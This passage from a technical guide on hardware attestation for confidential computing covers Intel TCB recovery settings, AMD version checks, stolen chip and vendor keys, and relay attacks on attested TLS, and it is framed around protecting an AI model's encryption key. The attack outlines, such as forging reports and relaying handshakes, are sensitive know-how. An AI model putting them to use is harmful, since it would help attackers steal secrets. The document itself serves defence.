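Suppose the provider installs the new TDX module on 990 of the developer's servers in March 2026 and overlooks ten, including server 412. With "early", the key server rates server 412 "OutOfDate" and withholds the model key. With "standard", it rates the server "UpToDate" until February 2027, even though Intel's public advisories describe the module's flaws. On May 12, 2026, a relying party on the default setting was ignoring three published recoveries.

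Scott_R_Intel says the purpose is to give customers more choice. The delay helps operators, who may have to wait for a BIOS update and restart thousands of machines. But it is a poor default for someone protecting a secret, and the name "standard" doesn't indicate that the data is a year old. Intel urges customers to make sure they understand the change, but a developer who never reads the post will probably get the weaker setting.

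Each recovery has a number, and a relying party can also request the table for any recovery between the two settings. In June 2026, when "early" meant recovery 21 and "standard" meant recovery 19, a developer whose provider had finished recovery 20 could have requested the table for recovery 20. The service also publishes a list of recent numbers, so the key server can check how far behind its own table is.

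With the "early" setting, any server that restarts without the fix on the day Intel publishes a recovery will fail to get the model key. Relying parties can allow a grace period. Intel describes a simple way to do this for SGX, by downloading the old table the day before the new one appears and using it until it expires, typically after 30 days. For recovery 21, a table downloaded on February 9, 2026, would have lasted until March 11. With the "standard" setting, the same method would extend the delay to almost 13 months.

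Writing a grace period into the acceptance rule is better than keeping the old table, because with the old table the key server logs a vulnerable machine as "UpToDate". Intel's documentation for Trust Authority, its verification service, describes such a rule, in which the relying party checks the rating, then the date attached to the server's version level, and then the list of security advisories that apply to it. The developer could accept an "OutOfDate" server for 14 days after a recovery, unless an advisory concerns a flaw that would expose the model key.

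After Intel stops servicing a processor, the next TCB recovery gives it no positive rating in the "early" table. For SGX as a whole, that point is still some years away. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Diamond Rapids, an upcoming Xeon generation, will be the last to support SGX.

### AMD leaves the minimum to the relying party

AMD also begins by fixing the flaw and raising the component's version number. The operator either writes the new version to flash memory, to take effect at the next start, or loads it into the running server. The chip then derives a new Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), and the provider or the developer downloads a certificate for it from AMD.

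An SEV-SNP report contains several sets of version numbers:

- The current version is the one the server is running.
- The committed version is the lowest that the firmware will allow the host to load in its place.
- The reported version determines which VCEK signs the report.
- The launch version is the one that was running when the virtual machine started.

The firmware version a server runs and the version it reports differ mostly during an update. The provider can load new firmware on all 1,000 servers while they continue to report the old version, which keeps existing certificates working. If the new firmware causes trouble, the provider can go back to the old version. Once satisfied, the provider issues a commit command, after which the firmware blocks older versions from loading and the reported version rises to match the new one.

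The developer should apply the minimum first to the reported version. Suppose the minimum for the SEV firmware is 24, and server 412 sends a report with current version 24 and reported version 22. The report fails the check, even though the server may well be running the fixed firmware. An attacker who broke version 22 could write "24" in the current field but would still have to sign with the key for version 22. The developer can trust the current field only if the report is signed with a key that the broken firmware couldn't calculate.

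After that, the developer should compare the committed version with the same minimum. Otherwise the provider could present version 24, receive the model key and then load version 22. The commit isn't a complete safeguard, because the host decides when to issue it, and on Milan an attacker can restore old firmware by rewriting the flash memory. Later reports from that server would show the old version, but the server would already have the model key.

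AMD has no equivalent of Intel's rated tables, so no default setting delays the developer by a year. But the developer has to read AMD's security bulletins, work out the right minimum for each processor generation and enter it by hand. If it sets the minimum before server makers have released the fix, all its servers fail attestation. In autumn 2026, server makers had not yet released the fix for Mior.

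### How the Secret network waited for a recovery

The best evidence of how recovery works in practice comes from *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the website at sgx.fail, which examined six common SGX vulnerabilities and measured how long manufacturers took to release a BIOS with the fix. The fix came almost two months after the flaw became public, though some products had it before then and others waited several months or never got it.

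They then looked at two applications. One was the Secret network, the blockchain whose enclaves all share a master key. It was vulnerable to AepicLeak, a processor flaw that exposed the keys enclaves use for signing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 5, 2021 | The discoverers of AepicLeak inform Intel |
| August 9, 2022 | The flaw becomes public, along with code to exploit it |
| October 1, 2022 | The researchers confirm that it works against Secret |
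| October 4, 2022 | Secret stops all new machines from joining |
| November 2, 2022 | Secret readmits processor types without the flaw |
| November 29, 2022 | Intel carries out the recovery |

For 112 days after the flaw became public, Intel's attestation service did not reject machines that lacked the fix. Intel had originally planned the recovery for March 7, 2023, seven months after disclosure, but brought it forward. Even under the new schedule, popular servers and desktops were not due to get their updates until January 2023.

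Secret ended its own exposure after 56 days by blocking registration. Until then, anyone could have bought an inexpensive PC with the flaw and joined by following the ordinary instructions, and their machine would have received a sealed copy of the master key. Breaking the seal takes expertise, but the owner can do it offline, even years later. The researchers extracted the key themselves, proved it by signing a message with a key derived from it, and then destroyed their copy.

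Secret's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before October 4 were potentially vulnerable. The figure is a lower limit on the risk, because an attacker could have prepared a machine without registering it on the blockchain, and nobody can establish whether that happened. Secret could protect future transactions by changing the master key, but it could not guarantee the privacy of past ones.

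The developer's weights are in the same position as those past transactions. A recovery stops server 412 from obtaining the model key through an old flaw, but it can't retrieve a key that the server has already leaked.

The other application was PowerDVD, the Blu-ray player that accepts outdated machines. The researchers used Foreshadow to take attestation keys from one such machine, and with them got CyberLink's service to send the disc keys to a program running outside SGX. The two failures call for different remedies. Secret received a favourable rating for vulnerable machines because Intel had not yet updated its data, whereas PowerDVD received the correct rating, "GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE", and accepted the machine anyway.

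The researchers suggest that Secret should automatically block registrations as soon as a serious flaw becomes public. This would also suit the developer, because a pause of a few days would cause little disruption. Servers that already have the model key would keep working, and only those that restarted would have to wait.

### What has changed since

Intel delayed enforcing an earlier batch of 2022 updates because they caused problems on some products. It had planned to enforce the fixes in its production service from July 19, 2022, but set a new target of no later than April 18, 2023.

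A relying party no longer has to wait for Intel in this way, since "early" data normally comes out with the disclosure. But the default wait has become longer. The 112 days that Secret's users had to worry about would now be a full year for an application on "standard".

Some flaws still become public before any recovery covers them. In an August 11, 2026 advisory on Xeon 6 processors, Intel (2026) announced a microcode fix and said it planned a recovery, but gave no date. The same day, Intel (2026) disclosed flaws in the TDX module, the worst of which could let a malicious host gain extra privileges. The flaws affect module versions up to 1.5.28 on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons. Recovery 21 requires only version 1.5.24, so a server can satisfy it and still have these flaws.

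Well-prepared operators can act before the tables change. The blockchain company Flashbots reported in *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) that it had dealt with two other TDX flaws from that day's batch on its affected systems before the flaws became public. The machines running BuilderNet were to follow shortly, and Flashbots saw little danger there because no one it distrusts has privileged access to them. It gave 1.5.25 as its patched module version. If its hosts have 4th- or 5th-generation Xeons, the more serious advisory still covers that version.

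Vulnerabilities are disclosed so often that it is hard to treat a recovery as a rare event. In November 2026, Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 further vulnerabilities, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) noted that some fixes were still pending or unavailable.

### Common mistakes and how they show

Most verification mistakes produce an ordinary-looking result, so the developer has to know which detail to check.

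| Mistake | What the result looks like | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The relying party leaves Intel's setting at its default | "UpToDate" for a server that lacks up to a year of fixes | Compare the table's recovery number with the newest one Intel lists |
| The operator installs the fix but keeps the old PCK certificate | "OutOfDate" for a repaired server | Download the new certificate and clear the cache |
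| The relying party uses an old revocation list | A valid signature from a revoked key | Check the list's date |
| The software treats expired data as a mere warning | "UpToDate" with a notice that nobody reads | Refuse expired data |
| The application accepts every rating except "Revoked" | "OutOfDate", followed by the release of the secret | Write down which ratings are acceptable |
| The relying party treats "SWHardeningNeeded" as a pass | The chip has its fixes, but the enclave's own code may lack protections it needs | Accept only measurements of programs that include them |
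| The relying party relies on the advisory list alone | "OutOfDate" with few or no advisories | Check the rating first |
| On AMD, the relying party checks the current version and not the reported one | A recent version number, signed with an old key | Apply the minimum to the reported version |

TEE.fail's bot for making fake reports came with a sample verification tool that contains an old, stored copy of the revocation list, so the fakes will go on passing that tool indefinitely. Intel asked relying parties to make sure they had refreshed their lists since 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9, 2025.

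Relying parties can also miss new data because they use an outdated interface. Intel planned to retire versions 2 and 3 of its certificate service on May 13, 2026. Software that still calls those versions should start to fail when its stored data expires, unless someone has configured it to ignore expiry dates.

An error in versions 1.14 to 1.23 of Intel's verification library could leave advisories about the TDX module off the advisory list, as Intel (2026) acknowledged in a security notice. Intel's breakdown shows that advisories are missing on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons when only the module is outdated. A server that has missed only recovery 21 is in this state. If the developer's rule accepted "OutOfDate" servers unless the list contained a dangerous advisory, an affected version of the library could let server 412 through. The rating itself was correct throughout, and version 1.24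 fixes the list.

Intel's tables have also been too strict. After recovery 19 in May 2025, the "early" tables required a BIOS update for some processors, including 3rd-generation Xeons, that should have needed only microcode loaded by the operating system. Intel planned to correct this on August 8, so operators who had followed the instructions got too low a rating for almost three months. Relying parties on "early" encounter such errors first. These errors inconvenience the developer, but a mistaken "UpToDate" is more serious because it could let an attacker steal the developer's model.

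Customers who leave verification to a cloud provider or to Intel should find out which setting the service uses and how old its data may be. Google points out in its review of TDX 1.5 that customers can delegate verification but must take responsibility for the decision to trust.

### What has to remain secret

TCB recovery works only if no one but the vendor and the updated chip can produce the new signing key, so the chip's root secret must be safe. If a thief has only a key for version 7, it becomes useless once relying parties require version 8. But a thief who has the root secret can also calculate the key for version 8. BadFuse made this possible on AMD's Milan chips.

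The vendor's own signing keys must be safe too, because a thief who has them can forge certificates or firmware for version 8 as easily as for version 7.

Before relying on a recovery, the developer should find out what the flaw exposed. If attackers could obtain only the old version's keys, the developer can raise the minimum version it accepts, replace the secrets it had sent to affected servers and continue relying on attestation. If they could obtain a root secret or a vendor's signing key, they could also forge a higher version number, so that number would not prove that a server had been patched.

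## Responding when an update cannot restore trust

A TCB recovery needs a fix from the vendor and a new key that the thief can't calculate. A relying party may have to respond without them if someone extracts a key from a current chip through physical access, if every chip of a generation can leak its root secret, or if the vendor loses a signing key. The relying party should always start by changing its own acceptance rule, which it can do in minutes without anyone's permission, because the vendor's help takes longer and may not come.

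### Blocking and revoking one chip

Suppose someone has used a memory probe, as in TEE.fail, to steal the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) of one fully updated Intel server. The developer with 1,000 rented servers has received a report that it believes is forged with this key. It should act in this order:

1. Block the machine's identifier on the key server.
2. Save the report and its certificates as evidence.
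3. Send them to Intel and ask for revocation.
4. Download the revocation list again once Intel has updated it.

Every PCK certificate contains an identifier that, according to Intel, stays the same when the machine's firmware version changes, so the developer can block all of a machine's certificates with one entry on its block list. Intel has to revoke each certificate separately, because its service issues a different one for each version level and revocation lists identify certificates individually.

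Anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine attestation key can ask Intel to revoke it by reporting the misuse to its product security team, but Intel doesn't state what evidence it needs or how fast it will act. For the TEE.fail researchers' bot, Intel updated its revocation lists 12 days after announcing the attack. A relying party that had downloaded the old list just before the update could have used it for another 30 days, so the bot's reports could have passed its checks until six weeks after the announcement.

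AMD offers no comparable way to revoke a single chip. It gives all chips' certificates the same serial number, and it allows only the root key to sign revocation lists, while an intermediate key issues the chips' certificates. The lists are therefore suited to revoking an intermediate key, not one chip's certificate. AMD could refuse to issue new certificates for a stolen chip, but existing ones last seven years and the thief would probably have saved one. So each relying party has to block the chip's identifier on its own.

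### Why nobody may know which chip to revoke

A forged report comes with the certificate of the chip whose key was stolen, so anyone who recognises the forgery also learns which chip to revoke. But a good forgery looks like any other valid report. Intel could revoke the bot's key because the researchers had publicised the bot. A thief who uses a key once, to steal one company's model, leaves Intel much less evidence of which key to revoke.

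Someone may also have stolen the key long before the current owner bought the server. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod points out that someone could extract the key while a machine is offline, or from a processor later sold second-hand, and use it months or years afterwards. Guarding the data centre from the day of installation doesn't protect against a key stolen earlier.

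### What the vendors offer after a physical attack

AMD announced no fix for the memory-bus attacks of 2025. Its notice *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* likewise announces no fix for a separate attack by people with access to the motherboard. In both cases, AMD's notice refers to the threat model in its technical paper on SEV-SNP, which excludes physical attacks. Intel also maintained, in its reply to Chuang and colleagues, that such attacks are out of scope.

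AMD can fairly argue that it never promised this protection, but a relying party can't easily apply the same exclusion because an ordinary attestation report doesn't include the chip's location. Without a fix, the vendor also has no reason to raise a version number, so the relying party has no new minimum version to require.

Elod asked Intel what the exact steps were for recovering from a leaked PCK, how long they would take, and whether an owner could inspect a server, renew its keys and then lock it up. The thread shows no reply.

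Intel's other documents suggest a partial answer for servers with several processors. A factory reset gives such a server new platform keys, from which Intel calculates a new PCK, so a PCK stolen earlier won't match the new certificate. The Fedora Project, which makes a version of Linux, recommends a reset when an SGX machine changes hands, though not as a remedy for key theft. The owner could inspect the server for probes, reset it, register it again and seal the case. The developer would then approve the new identifier and block the old one, because the old key keeps working until Intel revokes its certificate.

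The owner should find out from Intel what a revocation would cover before asking for one. Intel says its registration service refuses revoked processors. If Intel revoked the processor and not just the old certificates, the repaired server could never attest again.

A single-processor machine can't get a new PCK this way, because its PCK comes from a secret in the fuses. But a recovery done for an unrelated reason may help. Recovery 20 required new microcode, which changes the PCK, so a PCK stolen before then is useless against a relying party that requires the update. Recovery 21 changed only the TDX module, which isn't among the things Intel lists as determining the PCK, so stolen keys probably still worked afterward. Even when the PCK does change, someone who still has access to the machine can steal the new one.

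Some operators have decided they don't need to do anything. After TEE.fail, Secret Network told customers of its hosted AI service that physical access is effectively impossible in a certified data centre. That is too strong, since a technician can install a DDRop board in one short visit. Secret Network argued more convincingly that an outsider with a forged report would gain nothing without also redirecting users to a fake server. But this argument doesn't apply to the developer's key server, which sends the model key to any machine that connects with an acceptable report.

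### When every chip of a generation can leak its secret

If an attacker can extract the root secret from any chip in a generation, as BadFuse does on AMD's EPYC Milan, revoking individual chips won't restore trust. The relying party can refuse the whole generation, accept only chips it knows, or move to other hardware.

Refusing all attestation reports from the affected processor generation is the only one of these responses that reliably stops forgeries made with its keys. It is also the quickest, because a report's certificates show the processor generation. However, legitimate servers with processors of that generation also lose access.

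A list of known chips keeps those servers running and shuts out a stranger with a second-hand processor. But it doesn't stop an attack by a listed server's own administrator, so it makes sense only if the relying party is willing to trust the servers' operators. Secret Network took this approach after the WireTap attack on 3rd-generation Xeons, accepting only machines it knew and trusted. This made the network less open, because it had previously let anyone with suitable hardware join.

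Replacing the hardware works if the new chips don't have the same weakness, which is easy to misjudge. Phala (2025) announced on September 30 that it was shutting down its SGX machines because of WireTap and moving to Nvidia's confidential computing and TDX, which it described as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". Four weeks later, TEE.fail showed that a memory probe also broke TDX and applications based on Phala's own dstack software.

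Shen and Qin leave open whether AMD's newer chips prevent firmware from writing to the fuses that hold the chips' secrets, so a customer replacing Milan should ask AMD.

### What Intel changed for Gemini Lake

After a claim in 2026 that Gemini Lake's wrapping key had been extracted, Intel had to decide what to do about a whole type of chip whose root keys might be exposed. It learned of the claim on April 1 and a week later promised to update its certificate service to refer to a revised security advisory.

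Intel then announced "informational changes" only for processors with the code 706A1, one of the two codes it had listed. In the advisory, Intel says it will provide no additional mitigations for the affected products and recommends "existing security best practices and alternate security controls".

An advisory's name in the verification data only warns relying parties about the chip. Their software can reject the chip if it reads the list of advisories, but software that checks only the rating may miss the change, since Intel doesn't mention lowering the rating.

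Intel could have taken the stronger step of withdrawing its approval from all these chips. It wouldn't have had to list their certificates one by one, because its version tables apply to processor models and let it rate a machine "Revoked". Intel hasn't said why it didn't do this. It may have regarded the extraction as an unconfirmed claim, or wanted to avoid breaking software for people whose machines hadn't been compromised.

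Age may eventually have the same effect. Intel no longer provides baseline servicing for the 706A1 chips, so under its general policy the next TCB recovery should leave them without a positive rating in the "early" table. Relying parties on the "standard" setting would see that change a year later.

The developer does not have to wait for any of this, because its own key server can block these processors. Lauverjat had suggested blocking them to relying parties that don't use them.

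### Replacing a vendor's certifying key

Neither Intel's nor AMD's certificate specification describes how the company would replace a stolen root key. The steps below are therefore inferences from the designs.

The easier case is the loss of one of Intel's two intermediate keys. Intel would put the intermediate's certificate on the root's revocation list, create a new intermediate key and use it to issue new PCK certificates. The chips could keep their PCKs, because a certificate is only a signed statement about a key. But once the relying party downloaded the revocation list, every legitimate server with a certificate from the old intermediate would fail attestation until its operator installed the new certificate. Owners of multi-processor servers whose platform keys Intel doesn't store would also have to send Intel their servers' manifests again.

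A revocation list can't restore trust after the root key is stolen, because the root key signs that list. The thief could sign a competing list that revokes nothing. Every relying party would have to replace the old root certificate in its software with a new one, obtained in a way that didn't depend on the old key. Copies of the old certificate may be in the developer's key server, in cloud providers' verification services and in programs that nobody maintains. Intel's root certificate is valid until the end of 2049, so software that is never updated could go on accepting forgeries for more than 20 years.

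AMD could replace certificates more easily, because it creates them on request and has no stock to reissue.

### Replacing a vendor's firmware key

A lost firmware-signing key is much harder to replace, because the chips themselves have to stop accepting it. On Milan, the AMD Root Key also authenticates firmware. Shen and Qin found that AMD's chips recognise the key by a fingerprint in permanent memory, which AMD can't update. They also found fuses labelled for revoking three numbered public keys, with each setting stored three times in case a fuse fails. AMD may have planned for the loss of a key, but it hasn't explained what these fuses do or whether the chips already recognise a replacement.

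On Milan, AMD might also be able to install a new key through the undocumented fuses that one of the BadFuse methods exploits. But fuses can't be reset, so AMD might have only one chance, and a hostile administrator could write their own key there first or refuse to install AMD's.

Even a successful update wouldn't restore trust in chips whose root secrets the thief had already extracted with malicious firmware. The owner would have to replace those chips, and might not know which ones they were.

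| Stolen key | What has to happen to chips | What has to happen to certificates | What relying parties have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel intermediate | Nothing | Intel reissues those under the old key, and operators install them | Download the root's revocation list |
| Intel root | Nothing that Intel's specification mentions | Intel reissues the whole chain | Replace the root in every copy of their software |
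| AMD intermediate | Nothing | AMD creates new ones on request | Download the revocation list and the new chain |
| AMD root on Milan | They have to reject firmware signed with the old key, if they can | AMD reissues Milan's whole chain | Replace the Milan root, and refuse chips that still accept the old firmware key |

Until a new root is available, the developer should stop accepting the vendor's reports. If it can't do without them, it could, as a stopgap, accept only the exact public keys in certificates it saved before the theft. Someone who has stolen only a certifying key can create new certificates for a server, but can't sign with the private key in that server's chip. This measure fails if the theft actually happened before the developer saved the certificates, and it doesn't protect against altered firmware. The servers will also need new keys after their next security update.

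### Stopping releases to 400 Milan servers

Suppose 400 of the developer's 1,000 servers have Milan processors and the other 600 have 5th-generation Xeons. The developer reads about BadFuse and decides it can no longer rely on Milan reports.

The developer should first remove AMD's Milan root certificate from the key server and stop the software from downloading it again. All Milan reports will then fail verification, including those signed with a key that a cloud provider's machines share. The Xeons aren't affected. The developer can do this before knowing whether anyone has attacked it, and can easily reverse the change.

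According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the Secret network's developers stopped registrations in 2022 by revoking their own access key for Intel's attestation service. This also shut out new machines without the flaw. But a developer that checks reports itself can refuse one type of processor and still accept the others.

The 400 Milan servers will keep running with the model key they already have. The developer should stop sending them new secrets, then move users to the Xeons and shut the Milan servers down. It will lose 40% of its servers, so it may have to limit the service or rent more machines first. Shutting the Milan servers down gives an attacker less time to steal anything else, though it doesn't undo an earlier theft.

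Before changing anything else, the developer should copy the key server's logs to a place where they won't expire. The copy should include the full reports and certificates, the time of each request and the network address it came from, because a log that records only "accepted" is nearly useless for this investigation.

### Finding which secrets went to machines in doubt

The developer should list every secret it has ever sent to a Milan identity, starting from the first day it accepted Milan reports rather than the day Shen and Qin published their attack. Researchers could already extract Milan's root secret with physical access in 2021, and someone else may have found the software method before Shen and Qin did.

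The list should also extend beyond the 400 rented servers. If the key server accepted any genuine Milan chip, an attacker could have used one the developer didn't know about.

Suppose the cloud provider's records show that the 400 servers started 2,000 times in total, and each start should have led to one release of the model key. The log shows 2,003 releases to Milan chips. Two of the three extra releases came seconds after a connection failed and used the same enclave's public key, so they were probably retries. The third was for server 412, while the server was still answering users.

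This may indicate a forged report, but the host may instead have started a second copy of the developer's virtual machine on the same chip, which would produce a genuine report with the same chip identifier. The developer can ask the provider whether that happened, but the provider's administrators are among the suspects. Unless the developer has independent evidence, it should assume that the model key is no longer secret.

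Other entries in the logs may be worth investigating too:

| Sign | Harmless explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A chip requests the key while its enclave is still running | A retry, or a second virtual machine on the same chip | Compare the public keys and the start-up records |
| The same chip appears from two distant networks | The provider changed its network routing | Check whether other servers' addresses changed too |
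| AMD has certified two different keys for the same chip and versions | None, if both signatures are genuine | Save both certificates and stop trusting that AMD root |
| The key that signs an Intel server's reports changes | An update or a factory reset | Check the maintenance records |
| A report has a version number that the vendor hasn't released | The developer's list of releases is out of date | Refuse the report and check the vendor's bulletins |
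| A server's version number goes down | The provider removed a faulty update | Refuse it if it falls below the minimum |
| A Milan server restarts hundreds of times, and then its reports stop verifying | Faulty hardware | Block its identifier and replace the processor |
| The processor is a model that the developer doesn't rent | The provider replaced a server | Refuse the report until the provider explains |

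An unreleased version number is a warning sign that is easy to overlook, because many key servers check only that a version is high enough. Shen and Qin explain that someone with a Milan chip's root secret can sign reports for versions that don't exist yet. AMD issues certificates for future updates early, and these would match such a report. The key server should therefore set a maximum version as well as a minimum.

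The repeated restarts would come from the bit-by-bit version of BadFuse, which ruins the real chip's signing key.

A careful attacker can avoid most of these signs by copying the current version numbers and making the request when the real server restarts. A clean log is therefore only weak evidence that nothing happened, and the developer shouldn't readmit the Milan servers on that basis.

### Replacing the secrets that can be replaced

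The developer has to block the suspect machines before it replaces any secret. Otherwise, an attacker can use another forged report to obtain the new secret.

Secret Network's experience shows why the order matters. *Consensus seed rotation* describes how the network first replaced its seed, the master secret from which its machines derive their decryption keys. Existing machines fetched the new seed from a server after presenting attestation reports. Machines that joined later received both the new seed and the original, which the network still needed to read older data. A fake machine that joined after the change would therefore have received both seeds.

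In 2025, before the public disclosure of WireTap, Secret Network used an upgrade to stop accepting new machines, limit the network to a list of trusted ones and change the seed. It had no evidence that anyone other than the researchers had found the technique, and the researchers assured it that they had attacked only the test network. Changing the seed was still sensible because a theft might have left no evidence.

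For the developer, replacement helps with some secrets much more than with others:

| What the Milan servers had | What the developer can do | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access tokens for other systems | Cancel them, issue new ones and check how the old ones were used | Anything someone has already copied from those systems |
| The private key that identifies the service to users | Create a new key and revoke the old certificate | Prompts that users have already sent to a fake server |
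| The key for stored prompts | Encrypt the prompts again with a new key | Copies of the old encrypted files |
| The model key | Encrypt the weights again and delete the old files | Copies of the old encrypted weights |
| The model weights | Nothing | The whole model |

All 1,000 servers use the same model key, so the developer has to replace it on the 600 Xeons as well. How much replacing it helps depends on who might have stolen the old key. An outsider with a second-hand Milan chip may have obtained the key but not the encrypted weights. The stolen key is useless to them if the developer deletes every old encrypted copy before they can get one. An administrator at the cloud provider could already have copied the encrypted weights from any server, and a new key wouldn't stop them from decrypting that copy with the old one.

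The developer can't recall weights that someone has already decrypted, and may never find out whether anyone has. It should plan as if a competitor or a government could have this version of the model, which includes warning customers whose confidential data was used to train it. It can still protect the next version by encrypting it with a key that no Milan server ever receives.

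## Setting acceptance rules that depend less on one vendor

In the Milan case, the key server sent the model key to any genuine chip with current firmware. A relying party can set a narrower rule in advance. Several such rules block outsiders with stolen chip keys with little downside, but few stop a vendor acting under a government order, because most of the evidence they check is in a certificate that the vendor signs.

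### Requiring the newest versions

A strict minimum version protects the developer against flaws that the vendor has fixed, provided the old firmware can't calculate the new signing key. However, some servers then fail to get the model key after a restart because the cloud provider hasn't updated them yet. On Intel machines, the developer also has to choose the "early" setting, or the minimum will be a year old.

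The rule does not protect against a key stolen from a fully updated machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified as "UpToDate". That rating describes the machine named in the certificate, so it does not show that the rest of the report is true.

A minimum version also fails on processors such as Milan, so the key server should check the processor model too. Neither check stops a vendor that forges a report, because the vendor will write the newest version number and an acceptable model into it.

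### Listing known chips

If the key server accepts only the 1,000 chips the developer rents, a thief cannot use a key from any other chip to pass its check. Chuang and colleagues suggest using such lists, limited to chips that users know are in secure locations, to defend against memory probes.

Someone has to compile the list and keep it current. Sakurai proposes TEE Anchor, in which the organisation that runs the machines issues its own certificate for each chip's identifier. The key server checks the report as usual, then compares the report's identifier with the one in the organisation's certificate. In tests, the extra check added about 5 milliseconds per report. The organisation can also revoke a machine without waiting for the chip vendor.

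The larger drawback is dependence on the provider. A cloud customer usually doesn't choose which physical machine runs its workload, so the developer has to rent dedicated servers or get a list of machines from the provider. Sakurai adds that the provider can reset Intel machines before listing them, in case someone stole a key earlier.

A chip list stops only the crudest forgery by a compelled vendor, a certificate for a newly invented chip. The vendor can still put server 412's identifier, which is on the list, into a false certificate, or sign malicious firmware for the real server 412.

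The developer could make the list stricter by recording each chip's public key from the start, not just as a stopgap after the theft of a certifying key. Sakurai rejected this for TEE Anchor because the keys change with every TCB update, which makes the list hard to maintain. The updates also create a security problem, because the developer has to accept 1,000 new keys each time based on the vendor's certificates, and a thief could get a false one accepted. That would be harder if the developer collected the new keys during a maintenance window agreed with the provider and treated any other change as an alarm.

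A list of recorded keys gives little protection against AMD itself, because AMD can very probably calculate those keys. The list may work better against Intel if it also includes the key of each server's quoting enclave. Intel can't reproduce that key if it really erases the root sealing key.

### Proving which data centre a machine is in

A list of 1,000 chips is impractical for a customer whose workloads move around a large cloud. That customer may need to know only that a machine belongs to a provider it trusts to keep intruders away from the hardware.

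Google already offers this for TDX. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how the customer takes the chip identifier from the machine's certificate and looks it up in a public registry of Google's hosts. The entry shows the host's location and when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Google also puts a hash of the customer's project number, zone and virtual machine number into the report, so a report from another customer's virtual machine won't match.

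Flashbots has added the lookup to its verification software. The lookup would expose the machine in the basement lab, but only Google's customers can use it. Flashbots would prefer a scheme that any provider can adopt.

Intel has proposed a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The owner or its representative signs the statement, not Intel. The scheme is still new, and the first version of Intel's tool extracts machine identifiers but doesn't yet create the signed statements (Benny_Intel, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*).

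An endorsement can remain valid after the facts it describes have changed. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) warns that a dishonest operator could take an endorsed machine out of the data centre and keep using its endorsement until it expires. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, and the design has no way to revoke an individual endorsement. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes. The developer can also enforce its own limit by rejecting endorsements issued more than, say, 90 days ago.

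Some blockchain projects don't want to rely on a provider's claims. In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, several organisations jointly keep a registry of chips and their locations. Members may inspect a machine in person before a majority votes to add it. zkVerify (2025) reports that the first official ceremony covered five machines at two hosting companies. At that rate, the developer's 1,000 servers would need 200 ceremonies.

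All these schemes stop a stranger with a stolen chip key, but not a technician inside the data centre. They also don't stop the chip vendor, because Google's registry and Intel's endorsements both identify a machine by a number in its Intel certificate. A false certificate with a real server's number would be matched to that server's location.

### Relay attacks on attested TLS

A genuine report from a well-guarded server can still mislead a relying party if it arrives over a connection to a different machine. In 2026, researchers showed that many products had this problem.

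TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections, begins with a handshake in which the two sides exchange temporary public values and use them to calculate the same secret. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, which many designs send during the handshake so that the client can verify that it is talking to an enclave before it sends any data.

Suppose the report contains only a nonce from the client. An attacker between the client and server 412 can do the following:

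1. The client connects to the attacker and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to server 412 and passes the nonce on.
3. Server 412 returns a genuine report containing the nonce, and the attacker forwards it.
4. The client accepts the report and sends its secret over the connection to the attacker.

Putting the server's public key into the report makes this harder, because the attacker also needs the matching private key. But in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) found that it isn't enough. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for possible attacks, to analyse seven ways of tying a report to the handshake. All seven, including combinations of nonces, public keys and values from early in the handshake, allowed a relay. The vulnerability published as a result concerns attackers who have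 extracted a server's temporary TLS key.

A related attack, which needs no relay, diverts a client to a different server. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) shows that some protocols allow this. Intel's RA-TLS, for example, sends the attestation evidence in place of the usual server certificate, so the client learns what software the server is running but loses the normal check of whose server it is.

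The more easily a private key can leak, the more serious the relay attacks are. Sakurai argues that, for the better designs, an attacker would need physical access to the server, so a proof of location would be enough. This conclusion depends on leaving out software bugs and unknown flaws. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues maintain that the attacks work without physical access, and they mention an AMD Zen 5 flaw that made the processor return poor random numbers while reporting success. Software that relied on those numbers could create keys an attacker could guess. Proof of location is therefore a useful precaution, but it doesn't replace fixing the protocol.

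The fix is to finish the handshake before the server requests a report, and to include in the report a value derived from the connection's shared secret. The attacker in the example has two connections with different secrets, say 1111 with the client and 2222 with server 412. A genuine report made for 2222 fails the client's check, even if the attacker has server 412's private key.

The company Privasys archived two of its vulnerable implementations in September 2026 and moved to attestation after the handshake. The researchers then still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service vulnerable. Applications don't necessarily have to change. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties a report to the server's part of the current handshake and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds.

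A new binding can introduce new mistakes. Oina and Miladinovic announced in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that Cocos AI, the first affected vendor, had redesigned its protocol to tie reports to the session. The researchers' list also includes two critical flaws in Cocos AI's software from August 2026, one of which made it accept AMD reports whose free field was empty.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that these findings discredit one way of linking a report to a network session, not the hardware behind the report. Van Lare's company sells a competing design, but the point is correct. It also means the fix does not protect against a forged report, because a forger can write any value into the free field.

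The developer's key server already prevents the simplest relay attack. It encrypts the model key to the public key in the report, so an attacker who forwards the report receives only ciphertext. If the enclave creates a new key pair for every request, a key stolen from an earlier request is useless too. The developer's customers are more exposed because they send their prompts over ordinary TLS connections. Attesting those connections after the handshake adds an exchange of messages to each one.

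### Publishing firmware and certificates in a log

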